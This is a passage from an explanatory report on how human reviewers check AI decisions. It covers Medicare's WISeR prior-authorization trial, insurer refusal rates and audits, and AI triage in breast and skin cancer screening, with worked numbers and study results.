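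Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of patients have a certain disease. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and estimates a 30% probability. The AI reports 40% based only on the same shadow, so the radiologist's estimate should stay at 30%. But 40% is higher than the usual 20%, and a radiologist who counts this as new evidence will raise the estimate. With the average weights, and leaving out a constant in the model, it rises to 38%. The radiologists in the experiment typically acted as if missing a disease was twice as bad as a false alarm, which implies recommending treatment or follow-up above 33%. The AI's report would therefore lead this radiologist to recommend treatment or follow-up when the original estimate would not have.

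This kind of harm comes from counting the same evidence twice. Giving the AI too little weight can't cause it alone, because the radiologist still adjusts in the right direction, only not far enough. An insurance reviewer could also double-count evidence. If a file lacks the record of a patient's physical therapy, the software marks the criterion as unmet and the reviewer notices the gap as well, so one missing record can feel like two reasons for doubt.

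Agarwal and colleagues conclude that either a radiologist or the AI should decide most cases alone, and that radiologists should rarely see the AI's prediction. For refusals, this supports hiding the software's answer from reviewers when the software is unsure, as it is for many of the requests they receive. But they also advise letting a confident AI decide alone, which would leave its refusals unreviewed. The benefit of the clinical history suggests that review could also improve if reviewers could telephone the requesting doctor, because a reviewer who sees only what the software saw mostly repeats its work.

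These radiologists had no time limit and spent an average of 2.8 minutes on each patient. They weren't penalized for disagreeing with the AI, and nobody saved money when they found no disease. Because they actually looked at each case, their results are weak evidence about a doctor who signs 50 refusals in ten seconds. Hiding the AI's answer from that doctor would change nothing, since the doctor isn't looking at the case.

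### How reviewers change with practice

Agudo's participants judged at most nine cases, while an insurance reviewer may handle thousands a year and learns on the job how far to trust the software. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithms that assist people, 149 of them in medicine. Only 51 of the 274 addressed the possibility that users change their behavior over time.

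Wang and Baiocchi separate the effect of a tool on first use from the effect of getting used to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers without software catch 60% of wrong refusals. Those who see its recommendations for the first time catch 65%, because the software points them to the right pages. After a year they have stopped checking, and they catch 45%. The immediate effect, which is all a one-day experiment would measure, is a gain of 5 percentage points. Habit then causes a loss of 20, so the total effect is a loss of 15.

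If the software then breaks down and these reviewers catch 50% on their own, they have also lost 10 percentage points compared with colleagues who never used it. To measure these effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose randomly assigning reviewers to four patterns of use: always, never, starting at different times, or stopping at different times. A common alternative is to show each reviewer the software's answer in only a random subset of cases. This can bias the result, because a reviewer who has learned to rely on the software may also handle the other cases differently.

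### Why a reversal rate does not measure accuracy

Insurers and regulators can easily count how often reviewers overturn the software's proposed refusals. With *w* again as the share of these refusals that are wrong, *s* as the share of those that reviewers catch, and *f* as the share of correct refusals they mistakenly overturn, the reversal rate is:

*ws* + (1 − *w*)*f*

One number can't reveal three unknowns. The table gives four invented cases, each with 1,000 proposed refusals.

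| Software and reviewer | Wrong refusals proposed | Wrong refusals corrected | Correct refusals overturned | Reversal rate | Wrong refusals left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good software, careful reviewer | 20 | 18 | 0 | 1.8% | 2 |
| Poor software, inattentive reviewer | 200 | 18 | 0 | 1.8% | 182 |
| Poor software, careful reviewer | 200 | 180 | 0 | 18% | 20 |
| Good software, lenient reviewer | 20 | 18 | 162 | 18% | 2 |

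An insurer with a reversal rate of 1.8% may have excellent software or reviewers who barely check the refusals. In the first case, 2 patients are left with a wrong refusal, and in the second, 182. A high rate can also come from either poor software and good reviewers, or reviewers who approve too much.

A low rate of disagreement doesn't show how often a program's predictions come true. Agudo and colleagues report that prison officials in Catalonia disagree with RisCanvi, a program that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending, only 3.2% of the time. Yet only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. Those prisoners may still be more likely to reoffend than the rest, so the ratings aren't necessarily wrong. The officials probably don't know the 18% figure, since the program doesn't display it.

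To find out whether reviewers correct mistakes, someone has to establish the right answer independently. An insurer could have a panel of doctors reread a random sample of refusals without knowing what the software or the first reviewer decided. It could also mix in test files that should clearly be approved and count how many its reviewers refuse, as airport security tests screeners with fake weapons. Test files measure *s* directly, but only if they are as hard as real ones and reviewers can't recognize them.

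Reversals on appeal are even less informative, because patients and doctors choose which refusals to contest. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a federal report that PALTmed summarizes, gives good reason to suspect that many initial denials were wrong, but it can't show how many.

### The federal audit of denials

This problem doesn't affect the federal inspector general's earlier finding that 13% of denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. The inspector general's staff drew a random sample of 250 prior authorization denials that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers issued in one week of June 2019, and had experts review each case. The sample included denials that nobody had appealed, so the result is a much better guide to ordinary refusals than a success rate on appeal.

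With 250 cases, the finding has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. The denials are more than seven years old, and insurers' software has changed a great deal since. The audit judged the denials against Medicare's coverage rules, which don't apply to commercial insurance. It also did not separate decisions made with software from those made without it.

The share of final denials that are wrong also does not show how well reviewers correct software. The 13% could arise if 13% of the software's refusals were wrong and reviewers caught none of them, or if 27% were wrong and reviewers caught 60% of them.

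More recent figures show large differences between insurers. PALTmed reports that in June 2024 the denial rate for admission to skilled nursing facilities ranged from 0.4% to 23% across 19 companies. Humana denied 72% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation, according to the senators' letter, while 16 smaller insurers denied an average of 41%. Differences in patients or requests may explain some of the gap, but it is large enough to suggest that companies apply the rules differently, though the figures don't show what part AI played.

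### The missing comparison of denials with and without AI

In January 2026, Stanford researchers wrote in *Health Affairs* that no study had compared rates of denials or wrongful denials in reviews with and without AI (quoted in Becker's Payer Issues, *‘Risks of supercharged flaws’ persist in AI-driven prior authorization, Stanford researchers say*). They also complained that insurers have not disclosed how long people spend reviewing files that end in denial.

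Anterior's evaluation comes fairly close to testing whether reviewers correct wrong refusals, since nurses and software handled the same 7,166 requests, but it ended before the stage at which requests are refused. UnitedHealthcare's 2021 tests of its automatic authorization model compared denials with and without the model, but the company's minutes mention no independent check of whether the additional denials were correct.

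The *Health Affairs* article defines wrongful denials as those reversed on appeal, which could make comparisons misleading. If AI-assisted letters gave more persuasive reasons, fewer patients might appeal, and the number of "wrongful" denials would fall even if the decisions were no better. A better study would randomly assign requests to review with or without AI, then have independent doctors judge the refusals without knowing which group they came from. It would also need to check a sample of approvals, since otherwise a tool that approved every request would appear to make no errors.

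Such a study need not be very large. To detect a fall from 13% to 10% in the share of refusals that are wrong, it would need about 1,800 refusals in each group, or 3,600 in all. Medicare Advantage insurers denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or about 11,000 a day.

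## Medicare's WISeR trial of AI-assisted prior authorization

Since January 2026, traditional Medicare has been testing AI-assisted prior authorization in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, calls the six-year trial the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR. In each state, a private company uses AI to help review requests, but only a human clinician can refuse one.

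Traditional Medicare had rarely required prior authorization. WISeR introduced it for 13 services that CMS considers prone to fraud and waste, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds that won't heal. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026) counted about 207,500 people in the six states who received a service on the original list in 2024. That count is a better guide to the trial's reach than the 6.4 million people "potentially" affected cited by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, because the larger figure includes everyone with traditional Medicare in those states.

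### How a request moves through WISeR

A doctor who wants to give a patient a back injection sends the request to the state's contractor, either directly or through the regional company that processes Medicare claims. CMS expects an answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient, according to its *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026). Software can approve the request, but before refusing it, the contractor must have a clinician review it and confirm that it doesn't meet Medicare's coverage rules. The contractors employ these clinicians, according to a CMS fact sheet.

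This is referral for review, and the rule requires more than a clinician's signature. But it does not specify whether clinicians see the software's conclusion before they reach their own. A contractor can also dismiss a request without any clinical review if, for example, the patient's Medicare number is missing.

After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as necessary and ask to discuss it with a reviewer who has expertise in the patient's condition. Only a denied claim can be formally appealed, so the doctor must first give the treatment, bill Medicare for it and have the claim denied. Doctors may also treat the patient without seeking prior authorization, but the contractor will then review the records before Medicare pays.

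### Contractors earn money from refusals that stand

CMS pays the contractor nothing for approving a request. When a refusal stands, CMS pays it a share of what Medicare typically spends on that treatment in the area, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*. Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* reports that the share can be as high as 20%. If Medicare typically spends $10,000 on an implant, a refusal could earn the contractor up to $2,000 before CMS applies a discount.

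The contractor loses that money if the doctor resubmits the request within 120 days and gets it approved, or wins an appeal. It also bears the cost of reviewing every resubmission. These rules discourage wrong refusals that someone is likely to contest, but if the patient gives up, the contractor earns as much from a wrong refusal as from a correct one.

CMS audits the decisions and pays contractors less if they are inaccurate or late. But the reduction for low quality scores is only 5–10%, according to government records that EFF obtained by suing CMS. A 10% cut would lower the $2,000 to $1,800, and a contractor would make up the loss if careless reviews raised its number of uncontested refusals by just over 11%. CMS can also demand a corrective action plan, withhold payment or remove the contractor from the trial. Removal is a much stronger deterrent, if contractors believe CMS would do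 it.

### The exemption for doctors with high approval rates

Doctors can earn an exemption from review, often called a gold card, if they make at least ten requests over a period of up to a year and the contractor approves at least 90% of them. The exemption lasts at least a year, and the contractor may check up to ten of the doctor's claims in that time. CMS planned to start the exemptions in Washington on July 6, 2026 and add the other states quarterly, according to National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026).

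The threshold is high. If each of a doctor's requests has a 62% chance of approval, the early rate in Texas, the doctor has about a 6% chance of getting at least nine out of ten approved. At 84%, the Texas rate after further review, the chance is about 51%. Doctors' approval rates vary, so those who keep thorough records may qualify easily, while others may never qualify.

The exemption will also make WISeR's approval rates harder to interpret. As the doctors with the best records become exempt, weak requests will make up a larger share of those that remain, so the approval rate could fall even if the software and the reviewers don't change.

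### What the Texas approval rates mean

PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that Cohere Health, the Texas contractor, approved about 62% of requests on first submission, and that the rate rose to 84% after physician review. These figures come from a report by WP Intelligence, a research service of The Washington Post. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* describes the 62% as an estimate by federal and company officials.

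Out of every 100 requests, 38 were not approved at first, and 22 of those (58%) were approved later. Crowell & Moring's summary describes these later approvals as human reviewers overturning AI denials. But WISeR's rules don't allow software to deny a request, and Cohere says it uses its technology only to automate approvals. Two other readings of these figures fit the rules.

| Of every 100 requests | If software alone took the first step | If the first step included a clinician |
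| --- | --- | --- |
| 62 approved at first | Software approved them | Software or a clinician approved them |
| 38 not approved at first | Software passed them to a clinician, and nobody had yet refused them | A clinician refused them |
| 22 approved later | A clinician approved them on first review | A clinician approved them after the doctor resubmitted |
| 16 not approved | A clinician refused them | The second review failed, or the doctor never resubmitted |

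The published accounts don't show which reading is right. West's *WISeR Online Prior Auth Process for Original Medicare Shows Promise* reports Cohere's statement that it approves most online submissions in real time, which fits the first reading. But "on first submission" suggests that the later approvals followed a second submission. Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* also places the physician review after an initial refusal. If that is right, the 58% measures how often a second review changed a human decision. The success rate among doctors who resubmitted would be higher than 58%, since some of the 38 requests were probably never resubmitted.

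Over-cautious software could explain the later approvals only on the first reading. Cohere might have set its software to approve only the clearest cases, and clinicians should then approve a high share of the requests referred to them. Patients lose little if the clinicians answer quickly, but the company saves less staff time. With the invented review times used earlier, referring 38% of requests would save only 29% of staff time.

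When a refusal later becomes an approval, missing paperwork is at least as plausible an explanation as a mistaken first decision. RISE's *New report* says doctors told WP Intelligence about demands for extra documents and about elderly patients who had to make return visits solely to supply them. Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma, drives two and a half hours each way for his back injections. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* reports that he made an extra trip this year because of the new requirement, and that his clinic then wanted another visit so he could fill in a form about how he felt. If a refusal is reversed after a patient supplies a form like that, the first decision wasn't necessarily wrong given the documents available at the time.

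Reviewer leniency seems the least likely explanation, because the contractor loses its payment when it reverses a refusal. But a reviewer may still give in to a persistent doctor on the phone, and each further resubmission costs the contractor money.

Bair (2026), in *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare*, proposes that contractors disclose whether their AI extracts documents, sorts requests or recommends decisions. They would also state whether each refusal was due to missing paperwork, medical necessity or a treatment the patient had to try first. These records would help to settle the question by letting anyone count how many of the 22 approvals followed new documents and how many followed a second look at the same file.

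Commentators often compare the 62% with an approval rate of more than 92% in Medicare Advantage. National Law Review mistakenly attributes the higher rate to traditional Medicare. Even when the rate is correctly attributed, the comparison is weak because CMS chose WISeR's services for suspected overuse, so a lower approval rate is to be expected.

Texas is also a poor guide to the other states. In the first three months, two contractors together refused more than 20,000 requests, and Virtix Health, the Washington contractor, refused more than it approved, according to the records EFF obtained. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the Ohio contractor, told CMS that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request automatically until it was. A 100% approval rate in Ohio during that period would reflect this policy rather than the state's patients or doctors.

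### How long patients waited

The Office of Senator Maria Cantwell's *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, which is highly critical of the trial, reports long delays. At the University of Washington's medical system, approval used to take three days for standard requests and one day for urgent ones, but now took 15 to 20 days for both. Almost 100 patients there were waiting for epidural injections. The report also cites a Washington State Hospital Association survey of 16 hospitals, which found that procedures that had taken about two weeks now took four to eight.

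The "before" figures are doubtful. Most of these services needed no approval from traditional Medicare in 2025, so it isn't clear what took three days. Medicare's regional claims processors already reviewed requests for some services, according to a legal opinion printed in the Congressional Record (2026). The figure may come from those reviews. But the one and three days also match the limits that Cantwell's report attributes to CMS, so they may be targets rather than measurements. It is also unclear what the survey's two weeks measure, because the report describes them as the time to approval in one place and the time to complete the procedure in another.

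The evidence that waits under WISeR were long is stronger. Internal status reports obtained by EFF show that contractors missed the three-day limit for many requests, and one request went unanswered for 83 days. In summer 2026, CMS ordered Virtix to submit a corrective action plan for missing the limit. Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) points out that this finding concerned lateness, not the accuracy of the company's AI.

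CMS says in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* that it wants automatic approval wherever possible and expects most answers within 72 hours. It also warns that requests sent through a claims processor can take longer, because the 72-hour limit applies only to the contractor's part of the work. Virtix acknowledged procedural problems but called them a natural part of a pilot, according to OPB's *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program* (2026).

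### How much of the delay comes from human review

The prior authorization requirement itself causes some of the delay. A clinic that used to book an injection directly now has to assemble a file and wait for an answer, even if software responds in seconds. Curry's extra trips are part of this delay.

Other delays come from computer systems. Each request needs a tracking number, which Medicare's claims system can take 24 to 36 hours to produce. RISE reports that many numbers arrived days late and that claims processors rejected some numbers the contractors had issued. In Washington, Virtix's portal let only the employee who had submitted a request see its progress, so an office could lose track of the request when that employee was away.

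If Innovaccer approved every request in Ohio automatically at first, clinicians reviewing refusals can't have caused the early delays there. An executive at an Ohio urology group estimated that requests took two weeks. Another provider complained of waiting more than a month and a half for a tracking number, which is a systems failure regardless of who reviews the request. Clinicians may have caused some of the later waits, since it isn't clear how long the automatic approvals lasted.

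The clearest delays from human review occur when a doctor asks to discuss a refusal. Doctors in Arizona reported spending over an hour on the phone to arrange a conversation and then waiting weeks for it, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. A better portal wouldn't fix these delays if the contractor has too few qualified reviewers.

The published figures for the first decision don't separate the clinician's time from everything else. Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired mailman in Washington, waited more than seven weeks for approval of an epidural injection. He was refused on March 4 and approved on March 30, so he must have waited at least 23 days for the first answer and another 26 for the second. Nobody has said how long a clinician spent on his file in either period, but it was probably minutes.

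Contractors could estimate how much time human review adds by comparing response times for requests that software approved with those for requests a clinician approved in the same state and month. Both pass through the same portal and need the same tracking number, so most of the difference would come from human review, including the wait for a reviewer. Cohere's chief medical officer told WP Intelligence that most approved requests get a same-day response. If so, a system that refers refusals to clinicians can work quickly for most patients it approves, though this is weak evidence of how quickly it works for those it refuses.

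### Fewer treatments in the six states

Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the use of WISeR services in the six states and in other states, before and after the launch. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the remaining services by 19.5% in the first six months, both relative to the other states. Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

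Some of the decline may reflect treatments that were delayed rather than refused. If every treatment were postponed by one month, about one-sixth of them would fall outside the six-month study period, a drop of roughly 17% with no refusals. Delays in the six states were probably shorter than that on average, so they are unlikely to explain the whole decline. Data for the second half of 2026 should help, because monthly numbers would recover after a one-time postponement but stay low if the cause was refusals or discouraged doctors.

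### Attempts to stop the trial

In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that WISeR is a rule that CMS should have submitted to Congress before starting the trial. This allowed Democrats to seek repeal through a resolution that couldn't be filibustered in the Senate. On July 16, senators voted 50 to 46 against taking up the resolution (U.S. Senate, *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress*, 2026). The White House had opposed it (Wilkerson, *GOP blocks effort to end Medicare test of AI prior authorization*, 2026).

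The House Appropriations Committee voted on June 9 to bar CMS from spending money on the trial, according to National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026). The ban had not become law by the end of June, and no court had suspended the trial. EFF's lawsuit seeks records and does not ask a judge to stop the trial.

WISeR was still running in November 2026. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that within the first three months, CMS had sent at least four of the six contractors requests for information or for corrective action plans. CMS still plans to add services, according to the article, and a CMS planning document from June 2025 lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions. The current trial excludes emergency care and services where a delay would put patients at substantial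 risk, so adding the services on that list would make a 15-day wait far more dangerous.

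## Reviewing or skipping AI results that find no disease

Cancer screening gives clearer evidence than WISeR of which negative decisions were wrong. If software reports a mammogram as normal when the woman has a tumor, the tumor is usually found later, as a lump or on her next scan. Doctors call cancers found between a normal result and the next screening invitation interval cancers. Researchers can count these to estimate how many wrong negatives no one caught, although some interval cancers are fast-growing tumors that no one could have seen on the earlier scan.

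In Germany's breast screening program, only about 6 in every 1,000 women who attend turn out to have breast cancer. Having a human check every negative AI result would leave almost nothing to automate, so researchers have studied which ones a human can skip.

### How decision referral works

Most European programs have two radiologists read each mammogram independently. In Germany, if either of them sees something suspicious, they discuss the scan with a head radiologist and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, proposed a way to share this work with software, which they called decision referral. In the version that German clinics later used, it has four steps:

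1. The software gives each scan a score from 0 (least suspicious) to 1 (most suspicious).
2. If the score is below a low threshold, the software tags the scan as normal.
3. If the score is between the low threshold and a high one, a radiologist reads the scan without any hint from the software.
4. If the score is above the high threshold, the radiologist still reads the scan first without help. If the radiologist calls it normal, an alert marks the suspicious area and prompts a second look.

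The alert is known as the safety net. It reverses the arrangement in insurance, because here the software checks a human's negative decision.

Leibig and colleagues simulated the design on past scans, including about 83,000 from two clinics whose scans they had not used to develop the software. Alone, the software found 84.6% of the cancers, and a single radiologist found 87.2% with fewer false alarms. Combining them raised the share of cancers found by 2.6 percentage points compared with the radiologist alone and lowered the false alarm rate by one point, while the software correctly cleared 63% of scans. This was possible because the software made few mistakes on scans it scored very high or very low, and the radiologist read the rest.

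The simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every alert, which turned out to be optimistic. It also included only cancers that radiologists had found at screening, so it couldn't show what happens to cancers that both readers miss. Vara, the company that makes the software, funded the study and employed several of its authors.

### Twenty cancers among 154,891 "normal" scans

The PRAIM study used the design at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 463,094 women, of whom 461,818 had complete data. Vara employees were again among the authors. Two radiologists still read every scan, including those the software tagged as normal.

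The 119 radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI viewer or their old software. A scan counted in the AI group if at least one of the two radiologists who read it used the AI viewer.

| | AI group | Control group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 260,739 | 201,079 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Women recalled per 1,000, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |
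| Women recalled per 1,000, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Scans tagged normal | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Cancers that radiologists found in those scans | 20 | 25 |

The adjustment was necessary because some radiologists used the AI viewer to read the scans tagged normal and then switched to their old software for the rest. The researchers had to replace their planned analysis with one that accounted for who read each scan and how the AI had tagged it. After adjustment, the AI group had 17.6% more cancers detected (margin of error 5.7% to 30.8%) and slightly fewer recalls. Before adjustment, it had more recalls. The adjusted figures are the better estimate, but because the recall result changed direction, it needs confirmation from a randomized trial.

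Detecting more cancers doesn't always benefit patients. The one additional cancer detected per 1,000 women included 0.6 cases of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that sometimes never becomes dangerous. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that some women with this diagnosis may receive treatment they don't need.

In the AI group, radiologists sent 8,032 of the scans tagged normal for discussion, recalled 1,905 women and found 20 cancers, or one in about 7,700 scans tagged normal. The other 1,885 women recalled had further tests and did not have cancer. Reading a scan tagged normal took an average of 39 seconds, so reading each one twice would take roughly 3,400 hours, or about 170 hours per cancer found.

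The safety net showed radiologists 2,233 alerts about scans they had just called normal. They accepted 1,077 of the alerts and diagnosed 204 cancers as a result, ten times as many as radiologists found by checking scans the software had called normal. The second radiologist might have caught some of the 204 anyway, so Eisemann and colleagues probably overstate the benefit when they say these cancers would otherwise have been missed. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes GEMINI, a British study that used software only for this kind of check. Human readers decided without seeing the AI's result, and senior readers looked again if the software recommended a recall but the human readers had decided against one.

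The normal tag may have made radiologists in PRAIM less watchful. They found 13 cancers per 100,000 normal-tagged scans in the AI group and 23 in the control group, where nobody used the AI viewer. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag may exploit automation bias to prevent false alarms. But radiologists recalled 1.2% of the women with normal-tagged scans in the AI group and 1.1% in the control group, whereas careless radiologists would be expected to recall fewer. With only 45 cancers in total, chance or the radiologists' choice of scans could explain the difference in detection.

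### What would happen if nobody read those scans

Eisemann and colleagues estimated after the fact what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than with standard reading, and recalls would have been 15.0% lower. Radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer scans to read.

The share of reading time saved would be smaller than the share of scans tagged normal, as it is for insurers. Scans without the normal tag took longer to read, an average of 67 seconds per reading, so the 56.7% of scans with the tag account for about 43% of reading time.

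The 16.7% figure also overstates the benefit of skipping radiologists' readings of normal-tagged scans. Much of the improvement comes from the safety net, which a clinic could keep without skipping those readings. A fairer comparison is between using the AI system with the readings and without them. In PRAIM, skipping them would have missed 20 of the AI group's 1,679 cancers, or about 36 if radiologists would have found cancers at the control group's rate. It would also have spared 1,885 women a false alarm. A screening program could reasonably accept missing those cancers to avoid the false alarms, though the women whose cancers were missed might disagree.

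### One reader instead of two in Sweden

A more cautious option is to drop one of the two readers for low-risk scans. The Swedish MASAI trial tested this with a randomized design, which avoids PRAIM's problem of radiologists choosing their own scans. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for almost 106,000 women. Half had standard double reading. For the other half, software scored each scan, and one radiologist read the low-risk scans while two read the high-risk ones. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

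The trial's main measure was interval cancers over two years of follow-up. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents this as a 12% reduction, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had set out to rule out a 20% increase and narrowly did so.

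MASAI's other results were stronger. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, with the same rate of false alarms, and radiologists in the AI group did 44% less reading. This is the best evidence so far that AI can reduce human checking of low-risk scans without harming patients. But radiologists in the AI group also saw the software's marks, and any benefit from those marks could hide cancers missed by giving low-risk scans only one reader. Every woman's scan still had a human reader, so the trial doesn't show that AI can work without one.

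### Trials of leaving low-risk scans unread

The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested a strategy in which AI software classified low-risk mammograms as normal with no radiologist involved, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, describes results for 31,301 women who had mammograms between 2022 and 2024. The strategy cut radiologists' reading by 63.6%. Cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, and recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5%.

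Every scan in AITIC also went through standard double reading, according to *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) from ScreenPoint Medical, the company that makes the software. Radiologists were therefore a backup, and AITIC tested how the AI strategy would have performed.

Recalls rose by about 15% in AITIC but were estimated to fall by 15% in PRAIM. The two studies used different software, and the AITIC radiologists saw AI support while they read the remaining scans. They also recalled about seven more women for each additional cancer found, which is no worse than the usual ratio. Still, the difference is a reason not to rely on estimates made after the fact. The gains in AITIC also came only from standard two-dimensional mammograms. With tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional type of mammogram, detection and recalls stayed about the same.

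Whether skipping is acceptable depends on where a program sets the threshold. In the studies that *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* reviews, software cleared anywhere from 20% to 70% of scans. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, offer a method for choosing. They begin with the cancers that software would rule out but radiologists would have caught, and call the number *c*. Then they allow for a possible benefit: radiologists with fewer scans to read may find some of the cancers they now miss. If *m* is the number of cancers they miss among the remaining scans and *a* is the share they would newly catch, the number of additional missed cancers is:

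*c* − (*a* × *m*)

The researchers applied this to 114,229 past mammograms from one American institution, including 864 from women with cancer. The table compares a cautious threshold with one that balances the software's sensitivity (the share of cancers it detects) against its specificity (the share of healthy women it clears).

| | Cautious threshold | Balanced threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scans that nobody would read | 41,127 (36%) | 85,220 (75%) |
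| Cancers in those scans | 49 | 223 |
| Of these, cancers that radiologists had caught (*c*) | 30 | 141 |
| False alarms avoided | 2,444 | 5,803 |
| Cancers that radiologists missed in the remaining scans (*m*) | 129 | 66 |
| Additional missed cancers if radiologists newly catch 10% of those | 17 | 134 |
| Additional missed cancers if they newly catch 30% | None (9 fewer) | 121 |

Under the framework, a program that skips scans up to the cautious threshold misses one cancer that radiologists would have caught for every 1,400 or so scans it skips. The second half of the saving comes from skipping the scans between the two thresholds, where the program misses one such cancer for every 400.

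The claim that a program could skip 36% of scans without missing more cancers depends entirely on the 30%, which Bernstein and colleagues chose for illustration. They say the true figure is unknown. If radiologists found no additional cancers, the program would miss 30 cancers at the cautious threshold. PRAIM and MASAI suggest that AI support can help radiologists find more cancers, but much of that benefit came from alerts and marks rather than from having fewer scans to read.

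A threshold that works in one place may also fail in another. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research published through 2025 and found that accuracy varied so much between studies that each program should test the software on its own patients first. It concluded that the evidence supports using AI as a second reader and to sort scans, but not to replace the radiologist. The review, published in September 2026, describes interval-cancer results as still awaited, although MASAI had reported them in January. Those results strengthen the case for having a single radiologist read a scan, but they don't change the review's conclusion about replacing radiologists.

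### How much radiologist time this saves

Reading screening mammograms takes less of a radiologist's time than one might expect from the number of scans. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) calculates the time spent in Norway, where two radiologists read each of about 247,000 scans in 2024. Even at a generous one minute per reading, the work took the equivalent of 6.5 full-time radiologists, or 9% of the total at the country's breast centers. Replacing one of the two readers with software for every scan would save 4.5% of radiologists' time.

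More recalls could cancel out the time saved. Hovda and colleagues assume that a radiologist takes an hour to assess a recalled woman, the same time as 60 readings. Replacing one reader saves a minute per woman, so the saving disappears if the program recalls one more woman in every 60. That would raise Norway's recall rate from 3.2% to about 4.9%. With the same times, the additional recalls in the Córdoba trial would use up about a third of the time saved on reading. In Denmark, however, recalls fell when a program used AI to replace many double readings with single ones, according to RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*.

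Hovda and colleagues conclude that finding more cancers may be the main benefit of AI in screening. Their estimate leaves out license fees and the staff time needed to install and monitor the software.

### Skin cancer checks without a dermatologist

England has gone further in skipping human review for skin cancer than for mammograms. When a family doctor urgently refers someone with a suspicious mole, a health worker can photograph it through a magnifying lens, and software called DERM classifies the image. If the result is benign, the patient can leave the urgent pathway without a dermatologist looking at the picture. Otherwise, a dermatologist reviews the case. DERM is approved for use with or without a second read, in which a human checks its benign results.

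NIHR ARC KSS's *Evaluation of Deep Ensemble for the Recognition of Malignancy (DERM)*, a government-commissioned study of four sites, reports that dermatologists doing the second read overturned 36% of the software's proposed discharges, or 754 cases. Hospital dermatologists then discharged 307 of those patients. Seven of the 754 cases (under 1%) turned out to be cancer, mostly low-risk basal cell carcinomas. The reversal rate is therefore a poor measure of how often the software was dangerously wrong.

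The 754 reversals imply about 2,100 proposed discharges, so the second read found one cancer for every 300 cases. The company that makes DERM charges £17 per case for one of its dermatologists to do the second read, according to NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025). That comes to about £5,000 per cancer found, not counting the cost of seeing the other 747 patients whose discharges the second read overturned. In the evaluation's economic model, costs were slightly lower and health slightly better at every site without the second read, though the researchers called their results broadly inconclusive.

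In May 2025, NICE, which advises England's health service on new technologies, conditionally recommended DERM for three years while researchers gather more evidence. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* advises hospitals to consider starting with a second read, which they can drop once they are confident in how the system works locally. *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*, by the manufacturer, Skin Analytics, dates this clarification to December 2025.

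The second read continues for patients with black or brown skin throughout the three years. DERM appears to perform about as well for them as for other patients, but they make up few of the cases so far, and skin cancer is rarer among them. This is a sensible use of human review because the software's error rate is least certain for these patients.

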